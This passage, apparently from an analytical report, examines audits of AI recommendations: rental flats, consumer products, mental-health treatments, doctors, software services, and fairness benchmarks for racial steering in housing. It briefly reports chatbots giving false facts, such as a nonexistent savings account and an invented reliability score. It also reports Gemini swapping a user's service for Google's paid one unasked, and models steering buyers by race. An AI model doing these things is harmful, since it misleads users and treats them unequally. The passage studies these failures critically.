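Lo treats a rate of zero as the ideal. That is right for a single recommendation but not for a list of five, because a renter's five favourite flats can easily include some that the top favourite dominates. A better measure of omission would count only picks dominated by a flat that the model left off the list. That rate would be below 39%, though it is hard to guess how far below. Lo has released the results of every call, so somebody could calculate it.

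Lo prefers the rent gap as a measure because it stayed between $518 and $564 while the dominance rate tripled. The gap looks less stable in the experiment with only suitable flats, where it was $111 for ten flats and $465 for 40. It seems to stabilize only when the list is fairly long.

The rent gap also compares the median rents of two lists, but people don't rent the median flat. With 40 candidates, the cheapest flat was on 57.1% of Luna's lists. In those cases, a renter who read all five entries and took the cheapest would have lost nothing, even though the average gap was $465. The gap matters more in a tight market, where the renter's first choice may already be taken.

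### Did random picks really find cheaper flats?

Lo's most striking claim is that the models do worse than chance on rent, with a gap of $498 compared with $261 for a random draw. There are several reasons to be cautious about this claim.

Two thirds of the flats in each pool were unsuitable, so a random list of five contained fewer than two suitable flats on average, and about one list in eight contained none. Lo's formula leaves unsuitable picks out of the rent gap, so random lists are not penalised for them. The formula compares Luna's picks with only the suitable flats in each random list.

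Those flats were also much further from work. Luna's picks had commutes about 14 minutes shorter than the benchmark's and cost $237 more in monthly rent. Assuming 21 working days a month and the same saving in each direction, that is roughly $24 per hour of travel saved, which plenty of New Yorkers would pay.

The $498 also averages over three kinds of renter:

| Renter's priority | Luna's average rent gap |
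|---|---|
| Rent | +$624 |
| Location | +$1,122 |
| Commute | −$260 |

The location group raises the average and has the weakest benchmark. The data contained no measure of how desirable a location was, so Lo used the cheapest undominated flats as the benchmark. Without that group, Luna's average falls to about $186. Lo doesn't give the random figure for the remaining renters, so it is unclear whether Luna would still do worse than random choice.

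Another of Lo's figures points against the claim that models do worse than chance on rent. Luna's picks averaged the 36th percentile of suitable flats by rent, while random suitable picks would average the 50th. If the percentiles run from cheap to expensive, as they usually do, Luna's picks were cheaper than random ones. The claim shouldn't be repeated until someone reconciles it with this figure. The $611 gap under an exact rule is much better evidence that models overlook cheap flats, because it doesn't depend on the random draw.

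### Would the cheaper flat have been a good home?

Floor area was missing for 39% of the listings, so Lo didn't use it, and a flat that costs $900 less may be half the size. The models didn't have the floor areas either, so size can't be why they left out the cheaper flats.

The models may have left out some flats because the rents looked suspiciously low. In at least half of the 150 cases, the cheapest suitable flat cost about $1,600, compared with a sample median of $4,200. That is also the lowest rent Lo allowed after discarding the cheapest 1% of listings, so a handful of very cheap flats probably set much of the benchmark. A flat at that price might be a bargain, a single room, a home reserved for people on low incomes or a fake advert, and a careful letting agent might hesitate to put it first. Recalculating the gaps without the cheapest few percent of flats would show how much the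 gaps depend on them.

The sample as a whole comes from the expensive end of the market. Its median rent is 1.76 times the $2,385 paid by New Yorkers who had moved between 2021 and 2023 and received no help with rent, though some of that difference must be rent increases since 2023. Manhattan is overrepresented, and Lo excluded flats more than 1,200 metres from a station, which were $700 a month cheaper at the median. The $900 saving would fall to about $510 for a typical recent mover if savings are proportional to rent, but would stay at $900 if they are the same dollar amount at every rent. It isn't possible to tell from the study which assumption is right.

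This makes $900 a poor estimate of what a typical renter loses, but it doesn't affect the finding that the models follow stated limits and priorities well and rank long lists badly.

### Products that have been through a laboratory

Consumer organisations can measure what a listing leaves out because they buy and test products. In October 2024, the Australian organisation CHOICE asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Meta AI for five good products in several household categories and compared the answers with its own test results. CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* describes the five most dubious picks.

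One of the products ChatGPT recommended was a Samsung robot vacuum cleaner with a list price of A$1,699. It scored 25% for picking up pet hair, equal second worst in the test, and 33% for cleaning carpets. Cheaper models did better on both. This is close to strict dominance, based on laboratory scores rather than commuting times, although the Samsung may have been better in other ways. ChatGPT also praised the "great crispiness" of an air fryer that came third worst of 37 for frozen chips, and CHOICE found better air fryers for less money.

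The recommendations with the most serious possible consequences came from Meta AI, which suggested a bassinet and a portable cot that had failed CHOICE's safety tests because of a suffocation risk. The companies behind the two products disputed the results and pointed to outside laboratories that had passed them. If CHOICE is right, a parent who buys one of these instead of a safer model exposes a baby to a greater risk of suffocation, and a price difference is a poor measure of that loss.

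The British organisation Which? ran a larger test, described in Morgan's *AI told us to buy these 8 products*. It gave the free version of ChatGPT three kinds of request in each of 20 product categories. Fewer than half of the searches it analysed produced a good set of recommendations. The cordless vacuum cleaners that ChatGPT recommended averaged 58% in Which?'s tests, and the soundbars averaged 53%. ChatGPT also suggested a child car seat that was the subject of a Which? safety alert, and a smoke alarm that was slow to detect several kinds of fire and scored far lower than similarly priced rivals.

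One of Morgan's examples shows how an omission can cost money even when the recommended product is cheap. ChatGPT recommended a Canon printer that would use about £108 of ink a year. Some refillable printers use as little as £4 a year, but they usually cost more to buy, so someone who prints a few pages a month might be right to choose the Canon.

Both tests are better at finding bad picks than at measuring omissions. CHOICE doesn't report how many recommendations were good, and Morgan doesn't define a good set. Both organisations also sell access to their reviews, so they have an interest in showing that chatbots are a poor substitute. The CHOICE results are two years old, and Morgan's undated test is probably also from before 2026. A more useful test would report how far the best product on the chatbot's list fell short of the highest-scoring product within the budget.

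### Tests of newer chatbots

Which?'s *Can you get a good deal using AI this Black Friday?* (2025) compared chatbot recommendations with the deal its experts had picked as the best available, a Tefal air fryer on sale at Amazon for £79.98. ChatGPT and Gemini each listed eight deals, and neither included it. When asked about the Tefal by name, ChatGPT pointed to a second-hand one at £79.99, a penny more than a new one.

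Perplexity did include the Tefal, and cited Which? for its average price. In any test that uses published reviews as the answer key, a chatbot with search on can score well by finding the tester's own verdict. That may help the shopper, but it is little evidence of how well the chatbot judges products.

In 2026, Which? asked five AI tools 15 questions about money. One was about the best savings rates, and choosing an account for a simple deposit is largely a matter of comparing rates. None of the tools got it right. ChatGPT named an account that didn't exist, Copilot gave inaccurate rates and the other three couldn't identify the best ones. On £10,000 of savings, a rate half a percentage point below the best available would cost £50 a year. Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative, and OpenAI said it got different results in its own tests with search on. Those are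 fair objections to ranking the tools, but all five still failed the same simple question.

The results for cars were more mixed. In *Can You Use AI to Help You Buy a Car?*, the American organisation Consumer Reports asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the most reliable SUV with three rows of seats. The answers almost always included the Toyota Grand Highlander Hybrid, which Consumer Reports rates as very reliable. They also included the Buick Enclave, the Lexus GX and others that are nowhere near the top of its ratings. Gemini wrote that Consumer Reports had given the GX 100 out of 100 for reliability, but the real score was 46.

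Here the list included the good option, the Toyota, but a buyer who believed the false score could still choose the GX. Counting omissions does not capture this kind of loss.

A week before Black Friday in November 2026, the BBC asked four assistants for the best deal on a 55-inch television for £500 to £700. According to newmoney's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude και Alexa*, ChatGPT suggested a Hisense television at £499 from one shop and the same model at £649 from two others. It called the more expensive offer the safest because those two shops gave a longer guarantee. The £499 offer is cheaper for the same picture quality, but some people would reasonably pay £150 more for the longer guarantee. However, neither of the shops offering that guarantee still listed the television.

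Shoppers also leave needs out of their requests, unlike Lo's renters, who stated every limit. In November 2026, Visa published a benchmark in which models had to question a customer to discover such needs, then choose a suitable product or recommend buying nothing. According to menow.fr's *Une IA pour choisir votre TV ou votre PC ?*, 22 models succeeded in 57.2% of trials across 15 situations, and a given model succeeded in all three attempts at the same situation 34.2% of the time. That second figure would be about 19% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, so some combinations of model and situation must be reliably easier than others. Asking again would therefore help less than the overall success rate suggests. Visa sells services for shopping with AI agents, so it has a stake in how people see these agents.

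### Who ends up paying

A bad list costs money only if somebody acts on it. In surveys of its website's users in 2025, Which? found that 40% had used a chatbot to help with a purchase, but only 5% had bought a product that AI recommended. NerdWallet's *What AI Can (and Can’t) Do for Your Shopping* cites a 2026 survey by Product.ai, a company that verifies shopping information, which found that 86% of American shoppers who had used an AI assistant checked its recommendation against another source before buying.

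Checking protects people better against bad picks than against omissions. Someone who looks up the Samsung vacuum cleaner in a laboratory test will see its score for pet hair, and probably the cheaper models ranked above it. Someone who visits one of Lo's recommended flats will find that it exists, costs what the chatbot said and is within reach of work. But to find the better flat the chatbot left out, they would have to search the listings themselves, which is what they had asked the chatbot to do.

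## What is left out when the options are treatments, doctors or software?

Leaving out a treatment or a software service can do more harm than leaving out a good jacket. A patient who doesn't hear about a treatment can stay ill for months, and a program that depends on the wrong service can be expensive to rebuild. As with restaurants, a good answer leaves out most of the options, but in medicine many of those options would also be wrong for the person asking.

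### Treatments for 19 mental health cases

For *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues wrote 19 short cases. Seventeen describe conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress and chronic insomnia. The other two, a recent bereavement and mild stress in a new job, are controls that probably need no treatment. Each case has three versions, written as if by a clinician, a family member or the patient. The researchers paired each version with five questions, one open ("What would you recommend for me?") and one each about medication, therapy, procedures and apps. They sent each of the 285 resulting prompts to 41 models three times, which gave 35,055 answers.

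A language model picked out every treatment in the answers, and software matched the names to four lists the team had compiled from sources such as the drug database DrugBank. An option counted as recommended if an answer named it without advising against it.

| Type of treatment | Options on the list | Options in at least 5% of answers | Share of answers with the top option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 139 | 11 | 60% |
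| Psychotherapy | 69 | 7 | 84% |
| Procedures | 34 | 3 | 25% |
| Apps and digital tools | 101 | 12 | 44% |

(The last two columns are medians over the 17 conditions.)

Across all 19 cases, only 621 of the 6,517 case-option pairs reached 5%. The other 90% can't all be counted as failures, because the lists cover every class of psychiatric drug, whatever the condition, and include lobotomy and conversion therapy, which the team added to anchor the bottom of a rating scale. The 5% threshold also doesn't distinguish treatments that models rarely name from those they never name.

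Whether an answer mentions a treatment depends heavily on the question. For obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), deep brain stimulation, which requires surgery to implant electrodes, appeared in 95% of answers about procedures but in 13% of answers to the open question. Patients and family members who asked about procedures gave brain stimulation as an example. Leaving it out of a general answer is reasonable, since 382 of the 408 answers that mentioned it reserved it for people whom other treatments had failed.

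Flathers and colleagues also had 29 of the models rate every option as a first choice for each case, from −3 (harmful) to +3 (excellent). For all 19 cases and all four lists, models tended to recommend an option more often when they rated it higher (the median rank correlation was 0.57). So they mostly leave out options they rate poorly, though the ratings may be wrong.

### A drug that patients seldom hear about

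Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the FDA, the American medicines regulator, has approved for binge-eating disorder. How often models recommended it depended on who was asking:

| Question | Clinician | Family member | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you recommend? | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| Are there any medications you would recommend? | 91% | 83% | 79% |

In reply to the open question, 25 of the 41 models recommended the option to the clinician all three times but never to the patient. Twenty of the models that rated the options never recommended it to the patient unless the question was about medication. Those 20 models still gave it an average rating of +2.2 for that patient.

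The ratings suggest that the models had the relevant information about the drug and judged it a good choice, but didn't mention it. With L.L.Bean's jackets, by contrast, nobody could tell whether the models had failed to recall the brand or had ranked it too low.

The clinician's version also names the diagnosis, while the patient only describes bingeing four or five nights a week. That difference probably explains some of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it, because the drug came up 79% of the time when the patient gave the same description and asked about medication.

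Leaving lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, out of answers to patients looks worse than mentioning it cautiously, because a patient who never hears of the drug can't ask a doctor about it. Models that mentioned it were usually cautious. Of 265 answers that named it to patients or family members, 191 referred to a prescriber and only four gave a dose. There is still a case for saying less. The models rated the drug below zero for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder. People with other conditions can also lose control of their eating, and a few typed lines may not be enough to tell these conditions apart.

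### Zoloft or sertraline?

Flathers and colleagues also searched the answers for the brand and generic names of three drugs. Among answers that named the antidepressant sertraline, the brand name Zoloft appeared in 16.5% of those to clinicians, 29.2% of those to family members and 35.3% of those to patients.

This concerns the name a model uses and doesn't show that models left out the cheaper drug. Zoloft and sertraline are the same medicine, and most answers that used the brand name also gave the generic name. Only 29 of the 1,349 patient answers that named the drug (2%) called it Zoloft alone. Models may be using the name that patients are more likely to know.

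Vyvanse, the brand name of lisdexamfetamine, is more concerning. Nearly a third of the answers that named this drug to patients or family members gave only the brand, compared with 8% of those to clinicians. A patient who reads only "Vyvanse" doesn't learn the generic name to ask a pharmacist for.

The same counts show a bigger difference in whether sertraline was mentioned at all. For the same cases, it came up, under either name, in 28% of all answers to clinicians but only 12% of those to patients.

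### Choosing between five invented doctors

*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) repeats the hotel experiment's design with five invented family doctors as the options. The person asking was new in town, had a chronic condition or was uninsured. In the main experiment, seven models were each given 3,024 of these choices. Six were small open models and the seventh was GPT-4o-mini, so the results may not hold for the assistants most patients use now.

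| Change to the doctor | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 points |
| $190 a visit instead of $90 | −20.0 points |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 points |
| Fifth in the list instead of first | −6.2 points |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +3.8 points |
| Remote appointments available | +2.8 points |
| 28 years in practice instead of 8 | +2.1 points |
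| Part of a university hospital system | +0.3 points (no detectable effect) |

(Names suggesting that the doctor was a woman or belonged to certain ethnic minorities also helped, by one to three points.)

Patients might reasonably weigh these factors differently. Twenty more years of experience counted for only a quarter as much as a large number of reviews. With 12 reviews, a rating falls from 4.7 to about 3.9 if two or three people give one star instead of five. The models partly accounted for this, since a high rating helped more when it was based on many reviews.

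Gillani and Baig estimate that the better rating is worth $157 a visit, but this figure is unreliable because it lies outside the $100 range of fees they tested and combines patients with very different priorities. The rating was worth $47 for the uninsured patient and about $350 for the other two.

Like the hotel experiment, this one lists every option in the prompt, so it can't show which doctors a model would never consider. Every invented doctor is board-certified, accepts new patients and works within 20 minutes of the person asking. A model that had to come up with the names itself might never consider a real doctor with no website and no reviews.

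To find such doctors, an auditor would need a design much like that of the restaurant census in Bali, with a register of every family doctor in a town and a set of open questions. But as Gillani and Baig point out, that design can't isolate the effect of a rating.

The experiment can reveal doctors who are shown to a model but almost never picked. In a small pilot, four newer Claude models were each given 50 of the choices. They picked at most 1% of the doctors rated 3.9 and about 40% of those rated 4.7.

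### When the choice is a line of code

Models also write software, which often depends on a company's product, such as a cloud host or a payment service. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 30 programming tasks. The researchers had listed at least five services from different providers for each task.

In speech recognition, almost 79% of the programs used Google's services. In cloud hosting, more than 30% used Amazon's and only 2% used Microsoft Azure, although a report the researchers cite gives Amazon 32% of the market and Microsoft 23%. Market share is a rough benchmark because it reflects what large companies spend, while the prompts asked for short Python programs. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", an odd way to request a cloud host.

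The study's main measure of concentration is a Gini coefficient, with a median of 0.80. It covers only providers that at least one model used, just as the Gini coefficient for Bali covered only recommended restaurants.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the models code that already used a particular service and asked them to debug it, extend it or translate it into another programming language. In 2.0% of 571,057 answers, the model replaced the service with another provider's. One of the researchers had seen this happen at work, when Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked to fix a bug in a program built on the open-source framework Dragonfly and rewrote it to use Google's paid speech service. Other replacements swapped a paid service for a simple Python library, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how often the change harmed the user.

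Fifty people with research or development experience each judged two of the altered answers, and they rated the answer acceptable in 87% of cases. The paper sometimes describes this as 87% of participants failing to notice the change. But participants were asked whether the model had followed the request acceptably, so some may have noticed the change and not minded. When the researchers pointed out the switch in the Dragonfly example, 66% of participants called it unnecessary.

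Coding agents can install a product as well as name it. Ong and Vikati (2026) tested Anthropic's agent in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*. They gave it requests such as "add user authentication" in four starter projects, without naming any product. Across 2,430 answers from three models, Stripe made up 91% of the picks for payments. The agent never made a traditional cloud provider its first choice for putting a project online. Redux, a well-known library for managing data in web apps, was never a first choice either, although the agent mentioned it 23 times.

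Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeats the test with Claude Fable 5. LaunchDarkly, a service for switching software features on and off, came up in 38% of the relevant answers but was never the pick. The model's most common choice overall, at 21.4%, was to write its own code instead of using a product. Doing so may well be right for a small new project. In all 16 cases where it built its own cache (a temporary store that speeds up a program), it also named Redis as the product to switch to later.

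Amplifying, which published both audits, sells private benchmarks to toolmakers. In the first audit, Claude Code extracted the picks from its own answers. Ordinary programming conventions could also explain much of the concentration, since *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents' choices of libraries closely follow the norms of each programming language. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found similar preferences in every model it tested, so asking a second model may not reveal the missing tools.

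When a coding agent picks a product, the user may not notice that there was a choice, as they would with a list of five headphones. Someone who asks for a login page gets one that works, and the product behind it may be visible only in one line of a file. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study that has yet to report results, notes that a developer who doesn't review the changes may discover a new dependency only through a security audit or licence scan. By then, other code may rely on it. Asking again also helps less than it does with a shopping list, because the agent will find the product in the project and probably build on it.

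### When is a treatment really missing?

A drug database is a poor standard for judging a medical answer, even though it is in one sense a complete set of options. A clinical guideline is much better because it includes only treatments with good evidence for a condition, often in the order in which to try them. The patient's history and other medicines then rule out some of those treatments, and leaving out a treatment is a mistake only if it is still suitable for that patient.

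When asked about OCD medication or treatment in general, for example, models recommended the antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone in about 84% of answers to clinicians but only 13% to 19% of answers to patients and family members. Nearly all the answers that mentioned these drugs presented them as additions for when the usual treatment hasn't worked well enough. None of the OCD cases mentions any earlier treatment, so the shorter answers to patients and family members left out little that the patient needed.

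*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) judges answers against published medical recommendations. Flathers and colleagues chose not to use an answer key because experts often disagree about mental health treatment. Their audit therefore can't measure how many of the omissions were mistakes.

Guidelines also differ between countries. The answers cited the FDA 19.9% of the time, the British guideline body NICE about 3% and any other national regulator less than 0.1%. All the requests came from American accounts and named no country, so favoring the FDA may be a sensible default. An auditor testing advice for British patients would need a list based on British guidelines.

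The list should also include doing nothing. For the person with mild stress in a new job, the models ranked "no treatment" first or joint first in 93% of their ratings. In response to the open question, they recommended an average of 1.6 things for this person, compared with 11.8 across all the cases. But when the same person asked about apps, the models recommended the meditation app Headspace in 84% of their answers.

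## Does changing the user's profile change what is offered?

In the mental health audit by Flathers and colleagues, models recommended lisdexamfetamine far more often to clinicians than to patients, but only the clinician's version of the prompt named the diagnosis, which may explain the difference. To isolate the effect of the user's identity, an auditor has to send two requests that differ only in an identity cue, the words that signal a user's group.

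### From estate agents to chatbots

Fair housing groups in America have tested estate agents this way for decades. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned racial discrimination in selling and renting homes, including steering, in which an agent guides people towards or away from certain areas because of their race. Buyers can rarely detect steering themselves because they don't see what the agent shows anyone else. In a paired test, two people of different races but with similar finances and needs separately ask the same agent for a home, and the organisers compare what the agent showed them. *Racial steering in urban housing markets*, a review of 36 such audits from 1974 to 1987, found that steering was widespread in many cities. Agents seemed to steer people by commenting selectively on areas at least as often as by showing them different homes.

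Researchers studying job discrimination used the same idea when they sent out résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* describes how others adapted this method to language models. Some early tests asked the model only whether to hire the applicant, and got mixed results. A list of recommendations gives an auditor more to compare than a yes or no, which hides smaller differences.

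A chatbot is in some ways easier to test than an estate agent, because an auditor can send it two requests that differ by one word, while two human testers always differ in manner and appearance as well as race. But a model's answers also vary when the requests are identical, and an identity effect has to exceed this variation, called the noise floor. In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' data, repeated answers had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.60, so the same overlap between a man's list and a woman's would not be evidence that gender mattered.

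### How FaiRLLM works

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, built a benchmark for this purpose called FaiRLLM. The version of ChatGPT they tested is long gone, but researchers still use their scores. The method has four steps:

1. Send a neutral request, in which a fan of a named singer or film director asks for K titles. In the main test K was 20.
2. Add one attribute, so that the request comes from "a female fan" or "an African fan", and repeat this for every value of the attribute.
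3. Measure how similar each of these lists is to the neutral list, for example by Jaccard overlap.
4. Average the similarities for each value over all the singers or directors, then compare the averages.

For an attribute value a and M neutral requests, the average is

Sim(a) = (1/M) × Σ_m similarity(list for a, neutral list)

The first fairness score, SNSR, is the range of these averages, and the second, SNSV, is their spread:

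SNSR = max Sim(a) − min Sim(a)

SNSV = √( (1/n) × Σ_a (Sim(a) − mean)² )

Here n is the number of values the attribute can take. (The V stands for variance, but the formula gives a standard deviation.)

Suppose three groups have average similarities of 0.70, 0.64 and 0.52. The range (SNSR) is 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18, which means that adding one group's label changed the list noticeably more than adding another's. The mean is 0.62, so the groups differ from it by 0.08, 0.02 and −0.10. The squares of those differences average 0.0056, and the square root is about 0.075.

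Zhang and colleagues used 500 singers, 500 directors and eight attributes. These are some of their results, using Jaccard overlap:

| Attribute | Films: lowest and highest similarity | Films: SNSR | Songs: SNSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.38 and 0.57 | 0.193 | 0.048 |
| Race | 0.33 and 0.49 | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| Gender | 0.46 and 0.55 | 0.087 | 0.018 |
| Religion | 0.34 and 0.41 | 0.065 | 0.055 |
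| Age | 0.51 and 0.54 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

When the attribute was race, the film lists shared about 13 of their 20 titles with the neutral list under one label but only about 10 under another. When it was continent, "African" changed the list most. Misspellings of "African", such as "Afrian", also changed it more than misspellings of "American".

### Equal scores and different lists

SNSR can miss an obvious difference in treatment because it compares each group's list with the neutral list, never with another group's. Suppose the neutral list has ten films. The men's list keeps the first six and adds four others, while the women's list keeps the last six and adds four different ones. Both have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43, with the neutral list, so SNSR is zero. Comparing the men's and women's lists directly would show that they have only two films in common, an overlap of 0.11.

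Measuring against a neutral list has the advantage that SNSR cancels out any change common to every label, which matters because adding almost any words to a prompt can change the answer. In the film test, labels describing a person's physique changed about six titles in 20, but they all did so about equally, so SNSR was only 0.0075. Someone who looked only at the overlap with the neutral list might have mistaken that change for serious discrimination.

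The cancellation fails if some labels change the answer for reasons unrelated to prejudice. When Zhang and colleagues wrote their film requests in Chinese, ChatGPT sometimes mixed Chinese and English titles, which lowered the similarity score even when the films were the same. A useful control would add irrelevant labels, such as "left-handed", and measure the SNSR they produce.

Some of the measured differences may also be due to chance, because answers can vary even at the temperature of zero that the team used. The team reported no confidence intervals. SNSR tends to be larger for attributes with more values, because there are more chances for an extreme result. With random noise alone, the expected range across ten groups would be nearly three times the range across two. The gap of 0.193 for countries is probably too large to be noise, but the gap of 0.018 for gender in music could be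 noise.

FaiRLLM's published SERP* scores look wrong. For a list of 20 items, SERP* gives 20 points for a match in first place, 19 for a match in second and so on, then divides the sum by the maximum of 210. Song lists with a Jaccard overlap of 0.80 share about 18 songs, so they should score roughly 0.8 even if the mismatches are at the top. The published scores for such lists are about 0.25. This doesn't affect the Jaccard results above.

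### A different list or a worse one?

When a list changes with the user's profile, the new list may be better, worse or equally good. *CFaiRLLM* (Deldjoo and Di Noia, 2024) therefore also checks the recommendations against films and music that each person is known to like. One example in the paper is a fan of comedy and action films. Adding that the user is female changes most of the recommended titles, but the new list contains as many of her known favourites as the neutral one, so the paper counts it as fair. Adding that she is also a teenager produces a list that is much closer to the neutral one but contains none of her favourites. The second list would score better under FaiRLLM, although it serves her worse.

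In the same experiments, combinations of attributes, such as being young and female, widened the gaps between groups more than single attributes did, especially for music.

*FairEval* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2025) added personality traits and tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The largest SNSR it found was 0.348. In one example, a neutral user asks for science fiction and gets *Blade Runner 2049* and *The Matrix*, while a female professor from the Middle East gets *Lawrence of Arabia* and *The King's Speech*. If she also asked for science fiction, this is a failure, because the model gave her background more weight than her request.

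Their personality score, PAFS, looks much more reassuring, at up to 0.9969 for GPT-4o and 0.9997 for Gemini. It is 1 minus the average distance of the similarities from their mean:

PAFS = 1 − (1/n) × Σ_p |sim(p) − mean|

Similarities of 0.70, 0.64 and 0.52 would give a PAFS of 0.93, although their range is 0.18. PAFS cannot fall below 0.5, and it would be 1 if every personality got a list with nothing in common with the neutral one. A PAFS of 0.99 therefore shows that different personalities changed the list by similar amounts, which could be large.

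Newer models have replaced all the systems in these three studies, but researchers still use the approach. In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) use SNSR and also test whether the model recommends films that the person liked. They treat a changed list as a warning sign, not as direct evidence of discrimination. When they balanced the training data by gender, the recommendations got worse and their measures of gender differences didn't improve. Balancing by age narrowed some differences with little loss of recommendation quality.

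### Where models tell people to live

Stereotyped recommendations can do much more harm in housing than in film, because a family may never hear about an area with good schools. In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, Liu, So and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-4 168,000 requests for places to rent or buy in the ten largest American cities where minorities make up most of the population. They varied the person's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income. An earlier round of 1,152 prompts, described in The Star's *AI can perpetuate racist bias in real estate, study finds* (2024), used profiles such as a Black woman with a family.

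They scored each area with an opportunity index. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which reuses their test, explains the calculation. The index adds up z-scores for seven census measures, where a z-score is an area's distance from the average in standard deviations. Income, rent and home ownership count toward the score, while poverty, unemployment, public assistance and the share of households with children headed by single women count against it. An area one standard deviation above average in income, one below in poverty and average in everything else would score 2. The index measures how well off the residents are, which isn't the same as how good the area would be for a newcomer. High rent, for example, raises the score.

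Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 steered people by race, tending to send minority home seekers to areas with lower scores. They also found that people who didn't mention their race got suggestions similar to those for white people, which they call default whiteness. This is a further reason for caution with FaiRLLM's approach, because if the neutral list resembles the one white people get, a group's similarity to it measures how closely the model treats that group like white people.

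In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering depends on the city and on what else the buyer asks for. They work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organisation. They told seven models to act as an estate agent and recommend five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York to a buyer who was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race.

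Some prompts gave only the buyer's race. Others added one of four sets of preferences, such as a quiet area with good schools and a sense of community, or a budget and a short commute. A third version also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities before answering. With 20 runs of every combination, each model produced 2,880 answers. The models, which had no internet access and have all since been superseded, were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Grok 2.

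For each race, Samad and colleagues calculated how often a model recommended each zip code and compared this with the share of residents of that race. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a zip code's two ranks and n is the number of zip codes. A value of 1 means that the more residents of the buyer's own race an area had, the more often the model recommended it. A negative value means that the model favoured areas with fewer such residents.

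Counting the statistically significant results in their tables gives the following picture. Each cell covers up to 28 combinations of model and city.

| Buyer | Race only | With preferences | With inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 towards, 0 away | 6 towards, 2 away | 5 towards, 0 away |
| Hispanic | 5 towards, 1 away | 1 towards, 5 away | 1 towards, 4 away |
| White | 6 towards, 0 away | 10 towards, 1 away | 10 towards, 0 away |

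("Towards" means towards areas with more residents of the buyer's own race.)

That makes 63 significant results out of 252, where chance would produce about 13, and 50 of the 63 point towards the buyer's own race. The pattern is real, but far from universal. Samad and colleagues write that adding preferences typically increased the number of models that steered, for all three races, but the counts show a clear increase only for white buyers. For Hispanic buyers, the number stayed the same, but the direction of steering mostly reversed.

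### How strong is the evidence of steering?

These correlations are a weaker test than they may appear. Mistral's correlation of 0.90 for Black buyers in Los Angeles has a p-value of 0.002, which corresponds to about eight zip codes. The city has far more, so the calculation evidently covers only those that Mistral recommended at least once. It therefore can't detect what would be the most serious kind of omission, areas that the model never mentions to Black buyers. If a model gave every Black buyer the same five zip codes, there would be no variation to correlate. This happened with Gemini for some white buyers, and those cases have no result.

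The tests also treat each race separately. If a model recommends mostly white areas to everybody, white buyers will show a positive correlation even though the word "white" didn't change the recommendations. A paired test should measure the difference between a white buyer's correlation and that of a buyer with no stated race.

The Chicago maps show that comparison and are more convincing. When families wanted a quiet area, good schools and nearby parks, GPT-4o and Claude directed Black families to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, often with low opportunity scores. When the request was the same except for race, white and Hispanic families and those of unstated race mainly got zip codes on the North Side, where the scores were generally positive.

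Results from one city can be a poor predictor of results in another. In Houston, when preferences were added, two models favoured areas with fewer Black residents for Black buyers, and three favoured areas with fewer Hispanic residents for Hispanic buyers. Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification there may have weakened the associations between race and place, but they didn't test this.

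### The same flats under different names

Lo's New York housing study, in which models chose five flats from a list of 120, found almost no effect of identity. Each request came in four versions: one with no name, one with a white-sounding name, one with a Black-sounding name, and one with a neutral name and a mention of a housing voucher, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The names came from the same published list as those in a well-known résumé experiment and changed from renter to renter. Everything else, including the order of the flats, stayed the same.

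Lo planned 48 comparisons with the neutral version, 36 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 12 for Claude Opus 5. They covered rent, commute, broken limits and how often the models picked a flat that another flat dominated. After correction for the number of tests, 47 showed no effect. In the other, mentioning a voucher made Claude's picks $27.60 a month cheaper relative to the benchmark. This probably helps someone with a voucher and could be a sensible response to their circumstances.

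For Luna, with the plain request, the differences in the rent gap were small:

| Cue | Change in monthly rent gap | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name | +$5 | 0.69 |
| Black-sounding name | +$8 | 0.53 |
| Housing voucher | −$17 | 0.25 |

The rent gap varied much more between identical requests, with a standard deviation of about $190, than between the four versions, where it was about $13. Lo had decided in advance not to call a difference a bias if it was smaller than the variation between identical requests, so the Claude result doesn't count as one. That rule is stricter than necessary, because averaging over many renters can reveal a real effect much smaller than the variation in single answers.

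Lo warns that the study would probably miss effects on rent of around $50 a month and could reliably detect only those above about $350. The evidence against a large effect seems stronger than that. For Black-sounding names, a difference of $8 with a p-value of 0.53 implies a standard error of about $12.50 and a 95% interval of roughly −$17 to +$32. The $350 appears to describe how much the differences vary between individual renters, and the average over 150 renters is far more precise.

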